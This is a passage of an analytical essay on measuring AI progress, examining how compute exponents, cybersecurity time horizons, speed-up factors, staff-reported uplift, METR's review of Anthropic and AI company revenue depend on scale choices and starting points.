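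The same substitution divides the yearly growth between computing power and algorithms. Globaia puts the long-run growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, which adds 0.23 index units. Better algorithms add 0.30, for a total of 0.53. When growth is measured in horizons, the two contributions multiply, so 2.4-fold from computing power and 3-fold from algorithms give about 7-fold together. Both totals are close to the observed 0.55 units and 7.6-fold.

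Comparing the two trends directly gives a different exponent. *METR Time Horizons* converts METR's original seven-month doubling to growth of 3.3-fold a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, the exponent is ln 3.3 / ln 4 ≈ 0.86. With the later doubling time of 129 days, the horizon grows about 7-fold a year and the exponent rises to 1.4. These figures are too high as estimates of the effect of compute alone, because they include all the gains from better algorithms. The k of Ho and colleagues avoids this problem, but it ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three generations of Llama, so the exponent could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.74.

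Even a precise exponent for compute would depend on whose working time is used to measure horizons. An uneven clock raises every horizon to a power, which multiplies the exponent by that power. The table uses two clocks from the section on what a doubling shows, one based on hypothetical slower people (a power of 1.25) and the other on the SWE-bench annotators (a power of 2.5).

| Source of the human times | Exponent for compute | Horizon multiplied by, for 10 times the compute |
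|---|---|---|
| METR's baseliners | 0.62 | 4.2 |
| Invented slower people | 0.78 | 6 |
| SWE-bench annotators | 1.55 | 35 |

An exponent below 1 means that doubling the compute less than doubles the horizon, so returns are diminishing, while an exponent above 1 means increasing returns. The annotators' figure is far too unreliable to use as an estimate, but it shows that changing how we measure task time can by itself reverse the conclusion. The logarithmic version avoids this dispute only because it assumes that the spacing of index points is meaningful. If we know only the order of the models, we can say that more compute helps, but the question of whether it helps logarithmically has no answer.

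Some models of AI progress build in a logarithmic relationship between capability and effective compute. The AI Futures Project defines its version of the ECI as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, set to match the current score of 161 and the current pace of 15 points a year. A chart of this index against effective compute on a log scale would therefore be a straight line regardless of how AI systems performed. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that its approach is circular, because one has to choose a measure of capability before calculating effective compute.

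### Horizons for hacking tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also calculates horizons in human time, for cybersecurity tasks. AISI and METR use the same unit, but their series differ in their tasks, in the people whose times they use and in the success rate they report. A difference between their doubling times therefore doesn't by itself show whether hacking ability is growing faster or slower than programming ability.

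The difference in success rate is the easiest to examine. Suppose one organisation reports 50% horizons and another reports 80% horizons for the same agents on the same tasks. Over a year, the 50% horizon rises from 60 minutes to 480, which is three doublings. If the slope β of the success curve stays at 0.86, the 80% horizon also rises eightfold, from 12 minutes to 96. If β falls to 0.70 over the year because the agents improve mainly on long tasks, the 80% horizon reaches only 66 minutes. The first organisation would then report a doubling time of 4 months and the second 4.9 months.

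The difference in success threshold is simple to remove, since METR publishes 80% horizons too. The difference in human times is harder to remove, because the two sets of times may not be proportional to each other. To compare them, one would have to time the same people on both sets of tasks, or both groups on one set. Without that, it is better to ask whether each series sped up or slowed down relative to its own past. If the choice of human times changes a series' growth rate by a constant factor, that factor cancels out of the ratio between its current and past rates, but the effect of a change in the mixture of tasks does not.

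### Speed-up factors and where they start

Some measures avoid benchmarks' arbitrary units by recording what an AI model accomplishes. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to make a training program run faster, and its score is the speed-up factor, or the old running time divided by the new one. This factor rose from about 3 to 52 across successive models.

Running time has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that the later program is 17 times as fast as the earlier one, or that the speedup doubled 4.1 times. It is less clear what this implies about the models. Improvements to a program multiply, so two changes that each double its speed make it four times as fast. The earlier model's speedup, a factor of 3, amounts to 1.6 doublings, and the later model's, a factor of 52, amounts to 5.7. By this count, the later model found 3.6 times as much improvement as the earlier one, rather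 than 17 times as much. The real sequence of improvements is probably less regular, since the first ones are usually the easiest to find.

A speed-up factor also starts at 1 instead of 0, because a factor of 1 means no speed-up. This makes little difference for factors as large as 3 and 52. Measured as gains over 1, they are 2 and 51, which are 4.7 doublings apart instead of 4.1.

It matters a great deal for smaller factors, such as estimates of uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the people who build it. An uplift of 1.2 means that a person with AI does as much in a day as they would have done in 1.2 days without it. Suppose three surveys, five months apart, give uplifts of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8.

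| Quantity | First survey | Second survey | Third survey | Growth between surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 17%, then 29% |
| Uplift minus one | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 100%, then 100% |
| Share of working time saved | 17% | 29% | 44% | 71%, then 56% |

The first row shows the output of a person with AI, the second shows the part of that output that AI adds, and the third shows the percentage of time saved on the original work. All three quantities have a true zero. Progress accelerates in the first row, holds steady in the second and slows down in the third. The time saved cannot exceed 100%, so its growth has to slow eventually.

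The AI Futures Project estimates the doubling time of uplift minus one and extrapolates to the point where AI could take over a company's programming. Subtracting one makes sense because an AI model that doesn't help gives an uplift of 1, and its contribution should count as zero. But this doesn't imply that the contribution grows exponentially. In the project's fuller model, the doubling time shrinks as that milestone approaches.

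Forecasts depend on whether uplift or uplift minus one is assumed to grow exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, gives median estimates that current uplift is 2, that uplift minus one doubles every 5 months, and that AI could do the programming alone at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If uplift itself grew exponentially from the same starting point at the same initial speed, it would double every 10 months and take 33 months to reach 20.

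The doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 about seven months later. Uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3, a factor of 12, so it doubled about every two months. The project lengthens this to about 3.5 months because the later model was above Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthens it again after hearing other researchers' impressions. The two survey results are also hard to compare, because the first is a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey.

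Subtracting one from the uplift also magnifies small errors in the early figure. If the first uplift had been 1.15 instead of 1.25, the doubling time would fall from 1.95 months to about 1.6. If it had been 1.4, the doubling time would rise to 2.4 months.

The AI Futures Project accepts that staff probably overstate the benefit and argues that this does not affect the doubling time unless the bias has grown. That is true if people overstate the gain by a constant factor, reporting, say, 0.25 when the real gain is 0.125, but not if they overstate the uplift itself by a constant factor. If every reported uplift were 1.2 times the real one, the real uplifts would be 1.04 and 3.33, and the gain would have doubled every 1.2 months. The claim therefore depends on what kind of mistake people make, which the surveys cannot show.

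### Several speeds for one company

METR's investigation of Anthropic, which ended in October 2026, shows how far apart such measures can be even when they describe the same workplace.

| Measure | Factor |
|---|---|
| Productivity that staff reported for themselves, October 2026 | about 12 |
| Code merged per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2021–2024 | 8 |
| Pace of Anthropic's own capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 |
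| The same comparison, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls and interviews. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated such answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because one person's gain does not speed up the company by the same amount. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to run.

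The figure of 8 is a count of code, which has a true zero but is only one ingredient of research. Kwa (2026) tried to convert it into an estimate of how much more researchers produce. He concludes that if each line of code is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model he tried implies that AI coding agents more than double a researcher's output. He says this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree. If agents write longer code than people would for the same purpose, the count exaggerates the gain.

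The 1.9 is the ratio of two slopes. Globaia reports that Anthropic's index rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, and METR's 95% interval for the ratio is 1.5 to 2.8. Like Epoch's ratio for 2024, this one depends on how the index's points are spaced. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Including other companies' models lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR considers this figure more accurate if Anthropic was catching up in 2025, but too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

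Applying the rule of 5 points per doubling to the new slope would imply that the horizon doubles every two months, but no one has measured a horizon growing that fast. The rule comes from models from 2025 and earlier, scored on Epoch's index rather than Anthropic's, and several of the models behind the steeper slope are unreleased.

METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, which can be read in two ways. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would give 1.8 times the original pace. If AI supplied 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, it would give 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 times. Globaia reports the AI Futures Project's figure as about 1.7. The two readings differ little for a factor of 2, but for a factor of 12 they would give 9.8 and 7.3.

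### Revenue

Money has a true zero and an agreed unit, and people spend it for their own reasons. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Its doubling time therefore fell from about 7 months to 5 and then to 4, which looks like another acceleration.

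Todd explains that the acceleration in combined revenue may come from the mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and triples it every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue goes from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270. Its annual growth rises from 3.6-fold to 4.8-fold to 6.7-fold, although each company grows at a constant rate.

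Revenue could still help relate index points to something outside the benchmarks. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points of the ECI. By the rule of 5, the horizon grows eightfold over the same 15 points, so revenue has risen slightly faster than the horizon. If this relationship held across companies and over time, each index point would correspond to a fixed percentage increase in revenue. But revenue would also have risen as customers learned to use existing models and companies built more data centres. The project lists the share of computing power used to serve customers and the profit on it as further influences, and it expects revenue to grow more slowly than it has.

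The project uses horizons, uplift and revenue to estimate in three ways when AI will be able to take over a company's programming. The estimates give similar dates, which its forecasters find encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent methods would be, because all three estimates use the same model of effective compute and the same people chose the parameters. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters, though one of them looked at the output of the simplified uplift model before setting his uplift figures.
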